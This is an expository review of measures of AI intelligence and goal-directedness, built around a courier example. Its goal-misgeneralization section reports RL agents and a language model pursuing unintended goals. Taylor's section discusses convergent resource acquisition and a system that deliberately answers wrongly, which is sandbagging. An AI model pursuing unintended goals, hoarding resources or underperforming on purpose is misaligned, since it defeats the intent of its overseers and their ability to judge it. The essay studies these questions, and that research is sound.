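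Hafner and colleagues use this one objective to derive many existing methods for making artificial agents learn and explore. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) distinguishes "evidence" from "divergence" objectives to explain how information-seeking behaviour arises. Both works use divergence as an objective for training and controlling agents, whereas here it is used to score finished performance.

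If p is the distribution of the places where a courier ends up, and τ is the goal distribution, the divergence is

KL(p‖τ) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/τ(x)) = −Σ p(x) log₂ τ(x) − H(p)

The term −Σ p(x) log₂ τ(x) is the expected improbability, which is large when the courier often ends up in places that the goal makes unlikely. H(p), the entropy of the courier's results, lowers the divergence. Hafner and colleagues paraphrase the objective as "optimize a function but don't be too confident".

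Suppose the dispatcher puts a probability of 0.85 on the depot and 0.01 on each of the other 15 places. Each arrival at the depot then has an improbability of −log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.23 bits, and each arrival elsewhere has an improbability of 6.64 bits. For each quantity, the table gives the average of its values in the four road layouts, and lower divergence is better.

| Courier | Expected improbability, bits | Entropy, bits | Divergence, bits |
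|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Fixed-route | 1.84 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Wandering | 6.24 | 4 | 2.24 |
| Misdirected | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |

We take the layouts separately because combining them would credit the fixed-route courier with variety that comes entirely from the road crew. If we first combined all four into one distribution, the courier's results would have an entropy of 0.81 bits and its divergence would fall to 1.03.

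The misdirected courier now does 4.40 bits worse than the wandering one. Of that gap, 4 bits are credit for the wandering courier's unpredictability (its entropy), and only 0.40 come from the parcels it delivers by luck.

There are reasons to reward entropy during training. Hafner and colleagues explain that the entropy term keeps an agent searching widely and guards against overconfidence. A courier who keeps trying many places may eventually find the depot. But a dispatcher judging finished deliveries gains nothing if the lost parcels are spread evenly over the town.

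### Flaws of the divergence score

A courier who reaches the depot on 85 per cent of days, and on the rest is equally likely to end at any of the other 15 places, matches the goal distribution exactly. This courier's divergence is therefore 0, the best possible score. The flexible courier, who always reaches the depot, has a divergence of 0.23 and ranks lower.

This happens because the objective is to match the target distribution. Hafner and colleagues contrast this objective with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent tries to make its observations as probable as possible under its own model. Such an agent would settle on the single most probable outcome once it had nothing left to learn, while an agent that minimises divergence would continue to visit the other outcomes in proportion to their probability under the target.

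We can score the couriers in the active-inference way by dropping the entropy and keeping only the expected improbability. The flexible courier then comes first, as it should. However, this score equals 0.23 plus 6.41 times the failure rate, so it adds no information beyond the success rate. The misdirected courier is again only slightly behind the wandering one.

The dispatcher might reply that 0.85 was too low to begin with. An instruction to take every parcel to the depot does not say what probability to put on the other places, and the scores depend heavily on that choice:

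| Probability on each wrong place | Flexible | Fixed-route | Wandering | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 2.51 | 5.34 | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.84 | 2.24 | 6.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.80 | 1.32 | 5.64 |

In the last row, the wandering courier ranks above the fixed-route courier, although it delivers one parcel in 16 and the fixed-route courier delivers three in four. The order switches when each wrong place has a probability of about 0.014. If the wrong places have zero probability, a single miss makes the divergence infinite, so the flexible courier scores 0 and the other three tie at infinity.

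Hafner and colleagues show that such numbers can come from rewards, by making each outcome's target probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. Under that rule, probabilities of 0.85 for the depot and 0.01 for each other place mean that the depot is worth about 4.4 more units of reward than any other place. But someone still has to decide what a unit is, as with α in Wentworth's equivalence between utility and description length. Hafner and colleagues also note that as the target becomes sharper, it outweighs the entropy and the objective becomes expected utility.

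One advantage of the freedom to choose is that the dispatcher can treat some misses as less serious. If the dispatcher raises the probability of the building next door to the depot from 0.01 to 0.1, and lowers the depot's probability by the same amount, the divergence for a courier who always ends up next door falls from 6.64 bits to 3.32.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(τ‖p), which is infinite if a courier never visits some place that the goal distribution allows. The flexible, fixed-route and misdirected couriers all score infinity, the worst possible score, even though the flexible courier is certain to arrive at the depot. The wandering courier ranks first with the only finite score, 2.80 bits, because it goes everywhere.

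### Crediting the method as well as the answer

The scores above use only where the courier ends up or what it earns. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) also considers how a system gets there. It describes intelligence as resolving uncertainty to produce a result or reach a goal. The path to the goal is a series of subgoals, each containing some information the system needs. Solving means extracting the information at a subgoal, and planning means choosing which subgoals to pursue. In chess, finding a good move is solving and working out a sequence of moves is planning, and even a brilliant move may not win the game.

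Hochberg cites a 2017 experiment by Duncan and colleagues as evidence that planning and solving can be separated. When an examiner divided complex problems into parts, people of different abilities performed equally well. The examiner had done the planning, so they mostly had to solve the parts.

The formulas changed between versions. Hochberg (2025), in *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*, has the simpler ones. Let Uₙ be the useful information that the system gains at subgoal n, Gₙ the useful information available there, and G* the total available on the best possible path. Rₙ is how much subgoal n contributes to the goal, and these contributions add up to at most 1. Then, in condensed notation,

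solving = Σ Rₙ × (Uₙ ÷ Gₙ)

planning = Σ Gₙ ÷ G*

The 2024 version combined them as solving × (α + β × planning), with α + β = 1. Solving is therefore necessary and planning adds to it, but someone has to choose how much. The 2025 version avoids that choice by setting each subgoal's contribution to its share of the best path, Gₙ ÷ G*. The Gₙ then cancels, leaving

intelligence = Σ Uₙ ÷ G*

which is the useful information gained as a share of what a perfect planner could have found.

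Suppose a courier has two subgoals. One is to read the address on the parcel, which identifies one of 16 places and so is worth 4 bits. The other is to find out whether road A is closed, which is worth 0.81 bits, so G* is 4.81. The flexible courier gains all 4.81 bits and scores 1. The fixed-route courier reads the address but ignores the roads, so it scores 4 ÷ 4.81 ≈ 0.83. The wandering courier learns nothing and scores 0, even when it happens to reach the depot.

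The misdirected courier deals with road A but gets no credit for the address, so it scores 0.81 ÷ 4.81 ≈ 0.17. The score is the same whether it misread the label, which is a failure in solving, or never looked at it, which is a failure in planning because it left out the most valuable subgoal.

Apart from the absolute value, this is the only one of these scores that ranks the misdirected courier above the wandering one, and it does so only if a mistaken belief about the address counts as no information. But the misdirected courier is certain of the wrong address, so it is worse off than a courier that knows it lacks the address and might ask. Hochberg allows for information loss, for example through noise, but the formulas do not specify whether a confident mistake counts as a loss. If it does, the misdirected courier's score could fall below zero.

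### Adjusting for difficulty

Hochberg also wants a score that gives more credit for hard goals. Difficulty is

D = C ÷ Q

where C is the complexity of the goal, meaning the useful information on the best path, and Q is the ability that we expect the system to have with goals of that kind. The adjusted score in the 2025 version is D times intelligence.

C equals G*, so it cancels out of the adjusted score, leaving Σ Uₙ ÷ Q. A harder goal can therefore raise the score only by offering more information to gain. The rest of the adjustment depends on what observers expect. If they expect a veteran courier to gain 4.8 bits and a trainee to gain 2.4, the trainee scores twice as much for the same delivery. The 2024 version divides by Q again, so the trainee would score four times as much. Hochberg acknowledges that expected ability is hard to estimate and suggests using a benchmark, such as a population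 average.

Help from tools or other people, which Hochberg calls proxies, enters the formula twice because it improves performance and also makes the goal easier. It can therefore raise or lower the adjusted score. A fixed-route courier who pays the road crew to lift the barrier would deliver more parcels but might get less credit for each one.

Neither paper calculates these scores for a real system, and Hochberg says they will be impractical to estimate, especially for living things. The 4 bits and 0.81 bits are easy to calculate only because the town has 16 places and four known layouts.

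### A good method with the wrong answer

Hochberg illustrates the problem with four cases, in which a system uses a smart or a dumb algorithm (an efficient or inefficient strategy in the 2025 version) and gets a right or a wrong answer. A smart algorithm with the right answer clearly ranks highest, and a dumb algorithm with the wrong answer ranks lowest. The order of the other two is less clear. A lucky guess earns full marks on a multiple-choice test, but an examiner who cares most about the reasoning would be more impressed by a good method that led to a wrong answer.

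Hochberg leaves the ranking open, but a remark in the 2025 paper favours the good method. Guessing the answer to a hard problem may bring a reward, even survival, but it gives the system nothing it can reliably use again. For example, the wandering courier that reached the depot by luck one day is no more likely to reach it the next.

The approaches disagree about whether the misdirected courier's skill with roads should count:

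| Approach | Wandering | Misdirected | What decides the misdirected courier's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer's cube test | At chance | Worse than chance | It never arrives, however long it tries |
| Reward in one town, +1 at the depot and −1 at the station | 0 | −1 | The payment at the station |
| Absolute value of that reward | 0 | 1 | It always gets the same extreme reward |
| Universal intelligence on a symmetric machine | 0 | 0 | It ignores rewards |
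| Divergence, in bits (lower is better) | 2.24 | 6.64 | Its results have no entropy |
| Hochberg's 2025 formula | 0 | 0.17 | It learns about the roads |

There is good reason to rank the misdirected courier below the wandering one when scoring results, but not by as much as divergence does. If a parcel at the station is no worse than a parcel in any other wrong place, the couriers' success rates on any single day differ by only one delivery in 16. The gap becomes much larger only if the same parcel is sent out repeatedly. A larger penalty needs a separate reason, such as thieves at the station.

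None of this makes the misdirected courier less skilled. Like the person who gets every true-or-false question wrong, it has an ability that a guesser lacks. A dispatcher should therefore prefer it if they can correct the address. If they can't, they would lose slightly fewer parcels with the wandering courier.

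## Measuring skill when the system's own goal differs from the intended one

The misdirected courier gets around every road closure, which takes skill if its goal is to reach the station. To credit that skill, an observer has to identify the courier's goal. The score also has to exclude trivial goals, because any system succeeds perfectly if its goal is to do whatever it does. Both problems became practical when researchers trained agents that fail in the same way.

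### Skilled agents in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

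Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent stays capable in new surroundings but gets little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

Three other games gave similar results. One agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent learned in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned reward for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

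The last agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so Langosco and colleagues call this misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

Success rates can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and kept going right when it missed. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the route to the end of a level often passes through the coin. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

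The agent may not even have a single goal. Each agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the estimates were highest just in front of the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Its estimates fitted the goal "reach the wall", while its actions fitted "go right".

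### What later work found

More varied training often prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few varied cases may not be enough. Suppose the depot and the station share a building on 99 of every 100 training days. A courier who always goes to the station loses at most 1 per cent of the possible reward. Training that only gets within 1 per cent of the best possible result may therefore produce this courier, even though the reward was correct every day. In their maze experiments, ordinary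 training produced the wrong goal until the two goals differed in about 10 per cent of the levels, or about 1 per cent in the easiest of three mazes.

They propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. The courier with the wrong address has no regret on days when both addresses are in the same building, so training concentrates on the days when they aren't and the mistake leads to high regret. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of those levels it later encounters.

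The proof assumes an ideal search for high-regret levels. Real methods did better than ordinary training in most experiments, but they failed when the revealing levels were too rare to find. In the maze with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward badly.

We can also try to predict which goal an agent will end up with. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new. In about 90 per cent of the held-back pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required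 this.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the agent with the yellow gem had favoured colour. Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, and swapping the order of the stages could change what an agent preferred. So the last reward an agent was trained on is an unreliable guide to what it pursues.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

To tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path it took. In the first, the system is an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. In the second, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without any goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

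p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) η(R)

where the sum runs over the possible reward functions and η(R) is how probable each one was before anyone saw the path. The device probability is a similar sum over rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test is low but the agent explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the device explanation does.

In a small grid test, the method correctly distinguished two policies that both failed to reach the goal. One reliably went to the goal's old position, and its path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the alternative. The other had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, and the method gave it only a 7 per cent chance of being an agent.

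We can use the same calculation to infer which goal the agent has, because each reward function becomes more probable in proportion to how well it predicted the path. When all roads are open, a fixed list of turns predicts the misdirected courier's trip as well as a goal does, so only an obstacle can distinguish the two explanations, as in James's test with the jar.

The result depends on the prior probabilities. Langosco and colleagues admit that sensible priors over goals are generally hard to choose, and that the sums soon become too large to compute outside small environments.

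### Goals as an observer's description

Comparing agents with devices assumes that a system is one or the other, regardless of who observes it. Three influential writers have argued instead that the answer depends on the observer. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can say a machine has beliefs or wants if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

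The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar view, which he called "the intentional stance". We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but both methods are usually too complicated. It is easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out which move would help. Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict this way has goals in the only sense that matters.

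Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, applied this view to intelligence in 2020. McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which left open what it means to have a goal. Sutton proposed that a system has a goal if we can understand the system more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on the observer as well as the system.

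On this view, two people can disagree about whether the misdirected courier has a goal without either being wrong. A clerk who knows nothing about the roads predicts its deliveries best by assuming its goal is to reach the station. An engineer with a copy of its rules and the list of closures can predict every turn, so assuming a goal doesn't improve the engineer's predictions.

The view also makes it harder to call any behaviour a success. Declaring after each delivery that the wandering courier wanted to go wherever it ended up would not help anyone predict tomorrow's delivery. It is still hard to say how much a goal must improve predictions, and over what baseline.

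### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They score a policy by how much better we can predict its actions when we assume it pursues a particular goal than when we assume it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

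1. Choose a utility function to test, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. List every average utility that some policy could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it.
3. For each of these averages, find the policy with the highest entropy that achieves it. This policy acts as randomly as it can, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
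4. Find the policy on this list that best predicts the real mouse, and subtract what a random policy would have predicted.

For the mouse, each policy in step 3 moves toward the cheese with probability

e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how strongly the policy follows the utility function. It is zero for random movement and infinite for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

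MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(action) − log (1/n)) ]

where π_β(action) is the probability that the predicting policy gave to the action the mouse really took, n is the number of possible actions, and the sum runs over the mouse's decisions.

The best value of β here is log 2, which gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 80 per cent. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random prediction, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. These scores use natural logarithms, and in bits they are 0.28 and 1.

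Step 2 includes every level of success because MacDermott and colleagues did not want to assume that only perfect agents have goals. It also includes policies that do worse than chance, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They mention a version that would make this score negative. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because a different β cancels out the rescaling. The score is also zero if the agent can't affect the outcome.

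If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses a set of possible utility functions and takes the highest score among them. For the mouse, the set has only three functions, since it may like cheese, dislike it or not care.

To apply this to the couriers, suppose each one's only decision each day is which of the 16 places to end at, and that utility depends only on that place.

| Courier | MEG toward the depot, bits | MEG toward the station, bits | Highest MEG for any ranking of places, bits |
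|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 4 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Fixed-route | 2.21 | 0.09 | 3.19 |
| Wandering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misdirected | 0.09 | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, the misdirected courier gets full credit and the wandering courier gets none. The 0.09 bits arise because a courier that never goes to a particular place is slightly more predictable than one that might go anywhere.

The fixed-route courier's 3.19 bits are more doubtful. Under the best-fitting goal, the courier ranks the depot first and its usual wrong place second. If the utility may also depend on which roads are open, the courier gets the full 4 bits, because we can suppose it wants to reach the depot on most days and the wrong place whenever road A is closed. Any behaviour can be counted as a success this way. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the most extreme case, in which every policy without randomness gets the maximum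 score for pursuing its own actions.

Any behaviour would look goal-directed if the goal could be to take those very actions, so "Measuring Goal-Directedness" lets the observer exclude actions from the goal. For example, the observer can test whether a mouse wants cheese without counting turning left as a possible goal. This works if the observer chooses the variables well, but an agent that strongly pursues something the observer left out will get a low score. The paper therefore describes MEG as the evidence that certain variables provide about a goal, and warns that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals.

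### The CliffWorld results

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but most of the top row between them is a cliff. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

They first made good policies worse by replacing some of their moves with random ones. With 10 per cent random moves, the score was 2.4 for the game's real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. With 50 per cent, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were close to zero.

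This is the expected direction, but the gap between the first two numbers is a reason for caution. The policy was built for the game's reward and then disturbed slightly, yet its behavior fit another goal far better. A random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward, so a slightly clumsy agent gets much less than a perfect one. The most random policy that gets equally little reward probably behaves quite differently from an agent that plans well and occasionally slips. An observer who relied on the best fit could therefore mistake clumsiness for the pursuit of a strange goal.

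In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured a perfect policy each time.

| Length of the goal region, in squares | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" concludes that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) falls as a task becomes easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The drop in MEG from one goal square to three supports this, but the score rises again at four. In the last column, the score stays high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the real one.

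The first row also shows a limit of the search, which found a utility function that scored 34.3 when the real reward scored 37.8. If the network could represent the real reward, the best utility function would score at least 37.8. The method guarantees only a lower bound on the best possible score, because training may miss the best function.

MEG also depends on where we observe the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would score about the same. MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG describes behaviour in a given set of situations and could change if those situations change.

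### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Three of their counterexamples change the story of the mouse and the cheese. In the first, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good and searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

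In these cases, every policy achieves the same utility, so the only policy on the list in step 3 is the random one. The searching mouse, the stone and the mouse near the black hole therefore all score zero, and MEG does not attribute a goal that isn't there. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise this for the maze without cheese, but object that all behaviour then counts as equally goal-directed. The objection is reasonable for the searching mouse, which may be trying hard, like the scientists who looked for an element that does not exist.

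Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. All of these goals predict the same run. Changing the maze can distinguish some of them, just as moving the depot could distinguish it from the bakery, but finer distinctions always remain to be tested, and the formula doesn't determine where to stop.

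They also put two competing mice in the maze. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, and the other is reasoning the same way. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limit, though it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

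Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That program did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take many internal forms. But the networks were simple classifiers that took no actions, and the program was given only their raw weights, so the result is weak evidence about larger agents.

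They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Dennett and Sutton would largely agree. The score is still not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables and the possible goals will calculate the same MEG for the misdirected courier. The observers still have to choose the variables, and they should use the same ones for every system they compare.

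### Trying without succeeding

The searching mouse raises the more general question of whether having a goal requires any success in reaching it. The researcher Adam Shimi argued in 2020 that it does not. Someone who plays chess badly can still be trying as hard as possible to win. Shimi called this aspect of behaviour "focus" and distinguished it from competence.

Shimi suggested measuring focus by using reinforcement learning to train many policies to pursue the goal, with different amounts of resources, and then finding how close the system's behaviour comes to any of them. A half-trained policy makes the mistakes of a system that is still learning to reach the goal, so a clumsy courier who behaves like one would have high focus. The misdirected courier would have high focus on the station and little on the depot. The result depends on the training method, since a system that learned differently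 might try just as hard but make different mistakes.

Tom Everitt and colleagues took another approach in 2025. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt's team first tests what an agent can do in simple settings, then calculates the best that an agent with those abilities could do on the full task. The agent's score shows how much of its ability it uses. This avoids mistaking weakness for lack of interest. The stone, for example, would not count as uninterested, because it has no abilities to use.

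Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate the two in a language model by examining both its behaviour and its internal states. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time to a goal square in a fully visible grid. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and six densities of walls, from an open field to a maze with no loops. They used ten random grids for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

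The main measure was accuracy, the share of moves that were optimal. It fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in full mazes. The entropy of the model's moves rose with both grid size and density, so the model also behaved less consistently on harder grids.

The third measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's moves and those of an optimal policy. This variant of KL divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when one policy never makes a move that the other allows. The divergence also rose on harder grids. It can be misleading because the optimal policy gives all optimal moves equal probability. If two moves are optimal and the model always chooses the same one, its accuracy is 100 per cent but its divergence is 0.31 bits.

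These results could mean either that the model was pursuing the goal less or that the goal was harder to reach. Arghal and colleagues therefore changed the grids in ways that keep the difficulty the same, by rotating, reflecting or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. They found no significant difference in performance, so the model was not simply following a habit such as moving right.

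The model sometimes picked up keys it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts. In another test, with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that collected too many keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with its instructions.

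Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal states, including where those states placed the model and the goal. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

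That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. A wrong move will often be optimal on some other grid by chance, because there are only four moves and sometimes two of them are equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers replaced the internal states in a single layer of the model with those from a different grid, its next move did not change in any of 456 trials. The move changed only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, so they have not yet shown that the model uses the reconstructed grid to choose its moves.

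### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

MEG and focus measure how clearly a system pursues a goal, but they give little weight to how hard the goal is. A system that always turns right in an empty corridor could get a perfect score. AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to measure this difficulty in a discussion that grew out of correspondence with Shimi.

Kosoy begins with the trick. We could call a policy intelligent if it is the best one for some goal and some beliefs about the world. But that is true of every policy, because the goal can be to follow that policy, or the beliefs can include a disaster for anyone who departs from it. The measure therefore subtracts the complexity of the goal and the beliefs. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U for which

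C(π′) ≥ KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs. C is complexity, ζ₀ is a standard mixture of environments that favours simpler ones, and the KL divergence is the cost of the assumed beliefs.

C is a weighted sum of a program's length, the time and memory it needs to run, and the time and memory needed to prepare it. The times enter as logarithms. Trying every combination of an *n*-bit lock takes about 2ⁿ steps, so it adds about as much to C as writing the *n* bits of the right combination into the program. If C left out time, chess would seem to require little intelligence, because a very short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game.

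The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has calculated g for a real system. Suppose the simplest policy that reaches the station under every closure has a complexity of 40 bits, and naming the station as the goal takes 10 bits. The beliefs put almost all their weight on the four road layouts and 1/4,096 on the standard mixture, which takes at most 12 bits. The misdirected courier then has a g of at least 40 − 10 − 12 = 18 bits, and the flexible courier has the same lower bound with the depot as its goal. If "take road A" can be described in 15 bits, this explanation does not give the fixed-route courier a positive g, because 15 − 10 − 12 is negative.

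Suppose we say that the fixed-route courier's goal is to do exactly what it does. Describing this goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the subtraction leaves about zero. One reader objected that any policy can be rewritten as a reward function at almost no extra complexity, and concluded that a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived goal, which is why that goal gets no credit. Other goals are easy to state but hard to achieve, and a policy that achieves one of them scores highly.

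The comparison uses the simplest policy that does as well as the system's own, so a courier can't raise its score by following needlessly complicated rules. Kosoy notes that when the goal and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power. Here the outcomes are policies, and the baseline assigns simpler policies higher probability.

The formula also measures success against the system's supposed beliefs instead of the real world. The mouse that searches skilfully for absent cheese can therefore score well, because we can suppose that it believes there is some. But we can't always use the measure to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. The misdirected courier may want to reach the station, or it may want to reach the depot and mistakenly believe that the depot is at the station's location. The two explanations could require nearly the same number of bits.

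Kosoy argues that g depends much less on the reference machine than Legg and Hutter's measure does, because changing the machine changes g by at most a constant. A policy whose g is infinite therefore keeps an infinite g whichever machine is used. For ordinary systems the constant can still matter, since a constant of 20 bits would be larger than the misdirected courier's entire score.

Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has an essentially well-defined goal and beliefs, which would help an observer infer them. A reader pointed out that even then, two different goals could have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, not necessarily to identify it. However, Kosoy thought the formal version of the conjecture was probably false as stated.

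### Goals that most other goals need

Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, roughly defines a system as intelligent to the degree that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, so called because agents with very different final goals converge on them. This definition doesn't require identifying the system's final goal. Taylor argues that it would be silly to call a machine that fills the world with paperclips stupid because it makes few staples. A machine whose goal was to make staples would behave in much the same way for a long time, since both would need energy, materials and knowledge. Steve Omohundro had called such needs the basic drives of AI systems.

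Like Kosoy's subtraction, this measure stops anyone from inventing a goal to suit a particular system, but it does so by using the same list of instrumental goals for every system. The wandering courier still has no knowledge of the roads and no spare parcels or fuel, even if we declare that it wanted to end up wherever it did. The flexible and misdirected couriers could score the same, because both have found ways round the closures, which would help them reach any address.

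Someone still has to choose the list, because which goals are useful for "most" final goals depends on which final goals we count and how much weight each one gets. Taylor's definition also counts the acquisition of resources, so the objection about wealth and strength applies again. A fair test would have to give every system the same starting resources and measure only what it gains.

The score also depends partly on the final goal. Taylor points out that a very impatient agent would neglect long-term resources, and that an agent whose goal was to die as soon as possible would gather none, even if it pursued that goal skillfully. Other goals might make an agent look unusually intelligent. An agent that likes to build varied and interesting structures may discover more useful technology than one that builds the same thing repeatedly.

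A reader objected that the proposal covers only part of what intelligence means. Gathering resources makes sense only if they can be used in a later turn, but a system can show intelligence in a single-turn task, such as answering one question. The reader regarded multi-turn tasks as a special case and concluded that instrumental goals may be a way to measure intelligence but can't define it.

Taylor replied that the important things an AI system might do, such as inventing new technology, take many turns, and that the proposal was mainly for judging the importance and risk of such systems. One could measure accuracy on a single question, but a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would then seem unintelligent. Taylor said there might be a corresponding measure for one-turn tasks but did not offer one, so the definition can measure almost nothing when a system with an unintended goal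 has only one turn to act.

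## Competence across many goals and what it implies

If a system accepts goals as instructions, an observer doesn't have to infer its goal. The observer can keep the environment fixed, give the system one goal after another, and record how often it succeeds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a general agent this way and prove that anyone who can question such an agent can work out how its environment behaves.

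### A minimum for every goal

Their environments have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal offers a choice between sequences of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

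The agent is a policy that takes the goal as one of its inputs. For every composite goal up to depth *n*, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible policy)

where δ is the permitted margin. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves some goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

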